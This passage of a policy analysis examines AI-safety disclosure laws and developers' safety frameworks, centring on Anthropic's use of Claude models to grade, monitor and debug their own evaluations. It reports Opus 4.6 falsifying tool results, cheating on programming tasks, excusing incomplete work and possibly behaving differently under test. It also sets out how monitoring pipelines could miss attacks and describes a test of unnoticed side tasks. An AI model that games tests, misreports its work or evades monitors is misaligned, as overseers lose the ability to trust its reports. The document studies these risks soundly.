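The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of how well AI systems complete tasks on their own. It added that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

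The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety. It would not comment on any investigation or say whether there was one.

#### Two ways of handling the same uncertainty

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had dangerous cybersecurity skills, so it acted as if the model had them. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it acted as if the model lacked that ability. The proxy tests may have justified treating the two abilities differently. Still, under OpenAI's own reading of the framework, the second conclusion allowed it to release the model without the extra safeguards.

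This is the measurement problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, with the proxy tests as the stand-ins. The dispute did not depend on whether an AI system had run or graded the tests. If one had, the public argument could have gone the same way, because OpenAI's statement gave readers no way to tell how often the proxies were wrong.

The case gives some support to the view that disclosure can work before a decision is made. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct only because both documents were public, and it did so within days. Writing the system card also seems to have made OpenAI address the wording before anyone outside had complained. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's side, says OpenAI conceded on page 29 of the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's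 standard.

However, OpenAI noticed the difficulty, explained it and released the model. It did not publicly seek a ruling or amend the framework before the release, though Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, describes SB 53 as letting a company change its plan whenever it needs to. The duty to disclose produced an extra explanation, but there is no public sign that it changed the release. It may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. For example, OpenAI might have classified the model less cautiously without a duty to publish its reasons.

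The documents are more useful for holding OpenAI accountable afterwards, because an investigator can compare the framework with the system card. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with High cybersecurity ability, that comparison might be almost enough to decide the case. If OpenAI's reading is right, the investigator would have to judge whether OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy was sound, and would need the proxy results, any expert disagreements and the Safety Advisory Group's records to do so. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its assessment, but not those files.

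OpenAI's explanation could also give it some legal protection. It can argue that it misled nobody because it published its interpretation on the day of release. That argument would be stronger against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

Gallagher describes similar disputes at three other developers. The Midas Project is a party to these disputes, so its accounts should be read with some caution, but they suggest that OpenAI's case was not unusual.

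In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that people had used that model for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

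xAI's case predates SB 53. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the limit did not apply to models designed for coding. xAI had chosen a clear number, which made the discrepancy easy to see, but it also decided which models the number covered. New York's employers have the same freedom to decide whether their software is covered.

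Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The scaling policy had promised specific safeguards, or a pause, once a model reached certain abilities. Gallagher calls the new framework much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The scaling policy stayed voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

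A company might have good reasons to keep the two apart, such as being able to update its research commitments without legal advice. But a law that makes developers keep their promises without specifying what they must promise gives them an incentive to be vague. A developer that promised to have experts regrade 500 of A's gradings before each release could face a penalty for regrading 400, while one that promised to review gradings "as appropriate" could regrade none and argue that it had complied.

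Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, says its strict promises also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a model dangerous could force a costly delay. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but his account shows how a well-meant rule can encourage premature reliance. When a release depends on a reassuring result, the people in charge have less reason to ask whether that result came from a reliable grader.

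### Trust, verification and minimum standards

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's basic design. The report argues that because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the grounds for them, and it gives public bodies a role in checking what they say. The earlier California Report on Frontier AI Policy first set out this "trust but verify" approach.

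This gives disclosure the further purpose of teaching lawmakers what to regulate. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex served that purpose even if it didn't affect the release. It showed legislators that a developer's safeguards could depend on an ability the developer had no definitive way to measure, and that nobody outside the company could settle in time what its framework meant.

Singer and colleagues do not consider the law sufficient. They say California will also need stronger arrangements for evaluating models, fuller reporting of serious incidents to the government, and a response to the possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research. They consider some basic questions unresolved, including how detailed a developer's framework should be. Their report discloses that several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the answers. One writer now works for Anthropic,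 another works for California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Critics find the law weakest in its "verify" part. Gallagher notes that SB 53 sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, provides no independent check that the developer followed it, and does nothing to stop the developer from weakening it. The confidential summaries help only a little, because officials can read them but outsiders cannot compare them with the public documents as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's.

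Gallagher also argues that audits alone would not be enough, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably find it compliant. This is a serious objection to counting on Illinois's yearly audits to stop developers relying on AI safety judgments too early, since Illinois's law sets no standard for checking AI graders.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who served on the Carnegie report's advisory group, takes the opposite view. He says the lack of detailed rules is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standard. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards and proposes an arrangement like the one for company accounts, in which an expert body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark make a related proposal,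 in which the government would choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

Ball's objection is strongest against rules that fix a particular test or score. A limit based on today's cybersecurity tests might, within months, be too easy to pass or measure the wrong thing. The objection is weaker against rules about who must check a judgment. For example, a rule could require someone independent to regrade a random sample of an AI grader's work, and require the developer to report the errors before release. That rule could still apply after the model, test or grader changed. The right sample size would change, but an expert body could revise it without a new law.

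A similar rule could deal with disputed wording. A developer that believed its framework was ambiguous on a point that decided which safeguards a model needed would have to ask the regulator before release and apply the stricter reading until it had an answer. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to raise the question of long-range autonomy with California officials before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Officials would need enough staff to reply within days, or developers could reasonably complain about the delay.

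## What followed when developers disclosed AI-assisted safety judgments

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed that an AI system had helped to test the model, although no American state law expressly required it to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports in a short section that the company used the model extensively, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". This is the closest real case to the invented company that used model A, and in one way it is more troubling, because Opus 4.6 was working on tests of itself.

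Anthropic also said that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could influence the tools that measure it. Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, its teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It said it was developing ways to reduce the risk. Outside criticism does not seem to have prompted this section, since Anthropic had already included it in an earlier version of the card.

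The statement is much better than boilerplate because it names the AI system, the work it did and the pressure on staff. But readers cannot tell from it which tests Opus 4.6 repaired, how many of its code changes people reviewed or how many mistakes they found. Outsiders had only Anthropic's reasoning from which to judge whether the risk really was insignificant.

### Whether the reassurance is circular

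Anthropic gave two reasons. It believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently across many situations. It also found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is circular to the extent that it depends on tests that Opus 4.6 helped to repair or interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 models trained this way has hidden harmful goals, that sound tests would catch nine in ten of those, and that harmless models always pass. A clean result then reduces the chance of hidden goals to about 1 in 490. If a harmful model had an even chance of spoiling the tests unnoticed, a clean result would reduce it only to about 1 in 90. If a harmful model could always spoil them, the chance would stay at 1 in 50, as it was before testing.

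Other evidence came from tests run by the AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research, and from Anthropic staff and some outside users who tried the model on ordinary work before its release. The first reason also rests partly on Anthropic's argument that people have used its earlier models so widely, including for important work, that someone would probably have noticed consistent harmful goals. The reassurance is therefore only partly circular, but the card does not separate the results that Opus 4.6 could have affected from those it could not.

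A bigger problem is that both reasons concern the model's goals. Bowkis and colleagues argued that a safety assessment can go badly wrong even when no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. A model with no hidden goal could misread an error message and "repair" a test so that it no longer measured anything dangerous. Showing that Opus 4.6 was not a saboteur would not rule this out.

Opus 4.6 also behaved in ways that would worry anyone relying on it for this work. Anthropic found that, during difficult tasks, the model sometimes falsified the results of software tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) adds that the model cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR also saw it excuse incomplete work as "directionally correct" or "unlikely to affect core functionality". Given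 these findings, the case for trusting its repairs needed evidence about the repairs themselves, such as how many a programmer had read and found sound, although the findings do not show that Opus 4.6 spoiled any of its own tests.

### What people checked

Anthropic supplied more detail on 10 February, a few days after the release, in a separate *Sabotage Risk Report*. The report examines whether Opus 4.6 might misuse its access to an organisation's systems and so make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by distorting safety research. It puts the risk at "very low but not negligible".

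Anthropic acknowledges there that it used Claude models extensively to grade, monitor and score the training and testing of Opus 4.6. It therefore considered whether those models might have colluded with Opus 4.6 to hide bad behaviour. Its main evidence against this comes from researchers who spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by searching for particular text or in other ways that did not depend on a model's score. They saw few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 and earlier models for its main automated audit, so Opus 4.6 was not evaluating itself.

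| AI-produced evidence | What the AI system did | What people checked | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated audit of behaviour | Opus 4.5 and earlier models ran and scored simulated conversations | Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts | Anthropic describes the misses in words and gives no rate |
| SHADE-Arena, a test of carrying out a suspicious side task unnoticed | A model graded the attempts | Researchers read "a small handful" of transcripts | Too few to show how often the grader was wrong |
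| Monitoring of staff's use of Claude Code | Opus 4.5 flagged about 10,000 cases a week; Sonnet 4.5 filtered and summarised them | A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week | Anthropic tested the first model but not the filter |
| Review of code before it joined shared company software | Opus 4.5 looked for errors and for changes that did not match their stated purpose | A person had to review the code as well | Only some research code went through this process |

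Anthropic also tested its automated auditor on models with known faults, which is like slipping runs with known grades into the set that model A was marking. Researchers told 10 versions of an older model, Sonnet 3.5, to behave in odd ways, and the auditor found the problem in seven without human help. One of the three it missed was quietly doing research badly, which is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill and is one of the main kinds of sabotage that Anthropic was worried about. With only ten cases, the auditor's true success rate could plausibly lie between about 35 and 93 per cent. Anthropic later improved its methods, but it had not repeated all of its tests of this kind on its newest models.

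Another check was less independent. Anthropic tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic observed nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, so anyone who doubts that Claude models can reliably judge other Claude models would have the same doubt about this result.

#### The code that ran the tests

These checks mostly concern models that grade transcripts. But a single faulty repair to the test software can affect every run, including the ones that people later read. Suppose a change to the water-utility test stopped the simulated control system from responding to any command. Every attack would fail, and an expert reading the transcripts would correctly mark each one as harmless. The expert could agree with the AI grader on all 6,000 runs and still not notice that the test was broken.

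The most relevant check for this kind of mistake is a person reading the code. Anthropic requires a person to review code before it is added to the company's shared software. The company says this requirement covers most of the important code for developing models and running its systems but only some research code, so it is unclear how much of the evaluation software a person reviewed.

The human checks on Claude Code were weaker still. Most of Anthropic's staff let it change code and run simple commands without approving each step. Riskier commands usually required permission, but Anthropic considers this a poor defence against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Nearly every command that staff see is harmless, so they stop expecting a harmful one, and their approval is little evidence that they understood the command.

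Automated monitoring made up for some of this. For more than 90 per cent of employees, Opus 4.5 examined at least a tenth of code edits and commands. In the largest trial, it caught 91 per cent of 187 invented attacks. Its warnings then went through the Sonnet 4.5 filter, which Anthropic had not tested. If that filter dismissed half of the real problems it received, the two models together would report only about 46 per cent of such attacks. Anthropic had also designed the monitoring to catch misaligned actions, so it might miss honest programming mistakes.

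### The decision to release

Anthropic could easily rule out one dangerous ability, fully replacing an entry-level researcher at the company, if a model scored below certain levels on automated tests. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels, so the tests could no longer settle the question. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher, even with better supporting software in the near future. The company's responsible scaling officer and chief executive made the final decision about which safeguards the model needed.

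The survey relied on human judgment, but it was not obviously more reliable than the automated tests. METR points out that five of the 16 respondents had at first given a different answer. Three thought it likely that the model could replace such a researcher, and two thought it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

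Public statements did have some effect on Anthropic's actions. In the system card for Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's abilities, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgments about whether a model had crossed the threshold. It kept that promise with Opus 4.6, but published the report after the release, too late for outside readers to use it to argue for a delay. There is no public sign that disclosing the debugging changed the decision either.

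### What outside readers made of it

Expert readers noticed the debugging statement almost at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began publishing a long commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6*, before the sabotage report appeared. In it, he complained that most of the card consists of "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. Anthropic's later account of tens of hours spent reading transcripts suggests that he overstated this. He also complained that Anthropic had given outside testers only days to examine the model.

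Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who singled out the use of Opus 4.6 on its own evaluation software. Wildeford gave Anthropic credit for publishing so much, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but worried that developers' checks were becoming less rigorous as their models approached more serious thresholds.

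These readers understood the statement and objected to it publicly, which few borrowers or software buyers would have done. Their objections were hard to enforce because they had no power over the release and were reluctant to be too hard on the company that had told them the most. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that "we can't simply punish the most transparent". Mowshowitz said he criticised Anthropic more than he would have if it had tested less or shared less, although he thought its competitors' practices were worse.

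Anthropic received some praise and a good deal of criticism for disclosing that a model had worked on its own tests. A developer that did the same without disclosing it would have avoided both, so others watching this exchange could conclude that they are better off not disclosing. A duty that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

Mowshowitz thought that releasing Opus 4.6 was probably acceptable, but he no longer trusted Anthropic's procedures to reveal the problem if releasing a future Opus 5 would be a mistake. On that view, Anthropic could have been right to release Opus 4.6 and still have relied on AI judgment too early.

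### What a reader with access could do

METR had much better access than the public. From 11 February it reviewed an unredacted copy of the sabotage report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about it. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk but was less satisfied with the reasoning. Several of its questions show what an informed reader can learn by asking about a disclosure.

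One such judgment concerned the environments Anthropic used to train Opus 4.6, which were sets of tasks on which the model earned rewards. Anthropic wanted to know whether any of them encouraged a model to seek power, but it had no precise test for this. It therefore gave Opus 4.5 detailed information about each environment and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18.

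This safety evidence was produced almost entirely by AI, and Anthropic disclosed it in a footnote, together with the instructions it had given the model. METR followed up and learned that the grader had failed on 4 per cent of environments. Anthropic staff did a basic review of those environments and did not find them more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor. It also recommended that Anthropic use several different models for such reviews and have people verify their judgments, so that a single model's blind spot would matter less. It is unclear whether Anthropic reviewed the failed environments because METR asked, but Anthropic's answers gave METR a better reason to trust the result than the published score did.

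Another exchange revealed a mistake. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 completed suspicious side tasks unnoticed in 18 per cent of SHADE-Arena attempts when a monitor could see its reasoning. It told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. The correction made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Nobody has said that an AI system caused the error, but it shows that Anthropic could miss mistakes in its checks and publish them in a system card, a possibility that the reassurance about the debugging did not address.

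METR's most important doubt was about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. If the claim is true, clean test results are strong evidence that the model has no such goals, and the circularity matters much less. METR recorded its view of the claim as "Uncertain". It thought the model could probably tell that many of the test scenarios were artificial and might have behaved differently as a result. METR had also seen misbehaviour that the tests missed, though none of it was severe.

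METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions on 12 March. So disclosure improved the safety case, but the improvement came about a month after the model went on sale.

METR also drew on evidence from after the release, saying it would have been less confident in its conclusion if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR could reasonably consider this in March, but Anthropic could not have known it when it decided to release the model in February. An outside reviewer who had to report before the release would have had less reassuring evidence and might have asked for more checks.

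The arrangement was voluntary, and Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review and could have vetoed its publication. METR reworded one minor point and said its main conclusions did not depend on the missing information. METR wants to move towards an arrangement without the veto, which a legal duty could remove immediately.

Even with this access, METR did not discuss the model's work on the software used to evaluate it. METR had plenty of other claims to examine, and the sabotage report gives that work less attention than it gives Claude models' roles as graders, monitors and scorers. A review of one document can easily leave out a disclosure made in another. If a law required developers to list every AI-produced result on which a release depended, reviewers would have a checklist.

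### What happened to the statement afterwards

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 17 February. The account of the release decision in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives conclusions about autonomy, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the Opus 4.6 card did. Unlike that card, it has no section on evaluation integrity. It also does not report on the measures that Anthropic had said it was developing.

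Readers can't tell from this whether Sonnet 4.6 worked on its own tests, another model did, or people had gone back to doing the work themselves. Anthropic's silence is as hard to interpret as that of the New York employers who posted no audit. The company may have thought this detail less important for a model that did not advance the frontier and had a lighter assessment.

Other warnings did carry over. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", and repeated the passage in the Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cards. It also quoted its earlier admission that existing tests could no longer track progress in cyberattack skills. A reader of the Opus 4.5 card learned little from the Sonnet 4.6 card. The one warning in the Opus 4.6 card that did not carry over was about how Anthropic had produced its evidence.

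The omission matters more because the safety case for Sonnet 4.6 reused arguments from the one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not write a full sabotage report for the smaller model. It argued that most of the earlier arguments still applied because Sonnet 4.6 was generally less capable than Opus 4.6, had gone through similar training and worked under the same monitoring. It described its alignment tests of Sonnet 4.6 as somewhat less extensive. Any flaw that Opus 4.6 had introduced into its own evaluations could therefore have weakened the case for Sonnet 4.6 too, yet the part of the card that explained the decision did not mention the debugging.

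Anthropic also used comparison to assess later models. In the card for Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and that catastrophic risks remained low with its existing safeguards. Such comparisons save work and are often sensible, but each conclusion is only as sound as the assessment it refers back to. Someone who wants to know how far AI judgment supports the latest conclusion may have to trace that support through several documents.

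Outside review also had trouble keeping up with new models. In May 2026 METR published *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a different Anthropic argument, that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR criticises the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also notes that neither the argument nor the review applied to Mythos Preview, so this careful outside scrutiny did not cover Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

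#### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. He thought Anthropic might have good reasons not to release it, since it could be specialised for internal work, too dangerous or likely to help competitors move faster.

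These are his guesses, and they show how hard it is to find out whether disclosure changes decisions. If Anthropic had held the model back because it expected critics to attack the evidence for its safety, disclosure would have influenced the decision in advance, as its supporters hope. But outsiders could not have distinguished this from a commercial choice. Smaller changes could also go unnoticed. A developer that postponed a release for three days so that its staff could reread an AI system's code changes, knowing that it would have to describe them, might never mention the delay.

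The public record therefore probably understates the good that disclosure does in advance. The record is also very small, and most of it comes from one company, Anthropic, which chose to disclose more than the law expressly required. A developer willing to publish an awkward fact may already be more careful than one that would publish it only if forced, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how a reluctant company would behave.

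The August report was also slightly out of date when it appeared, because it covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thought such a gap would have been fine a year earlier but was now a long time. An unreleased model can do a lot of work inside a company in a month, including on the tests of its successor.

### An AI search for past failures

Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure in its safeguards and again relied on an AI system to judge how serious it had been. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in everything people typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour, leaving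 62 others.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This disclosure is far more specific than the one about Opus 4.6. It names the AI system and its task, and gives the number of conversations the system flagged and the number that people read, so an outsider can see what the human check could establish. Reading flagged conversations shows whether Sonnet 5 raised false alarms but not how many dangerous conversations it missed, which matters more for the claim that the gap did little harm.

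Reading a random sample of the rest would hardly have helped. If Sonnet 5 had missed 100 dangerous conversations among 133 million, a sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including one. Planting conversations that experts already knew to be dangerous would be a better check. If the model flagged all 200 planted conversations, Anthropic could be fairly confident that it missed fewer than about 1.5 per cent of conversations like them. The test would not show whether the model could catch kinds of danger the experts had not thought to include.

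Anthropic also corrected the risk report it had published in February, after learning that a claim in it about the company's safeguards was wrong. Because the claim had been made in writing, Anthropic had a specific document to correct, but the correction came too late for any decision that had relied on the original. Anthropic said that, because of the discovery, it now thought there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".
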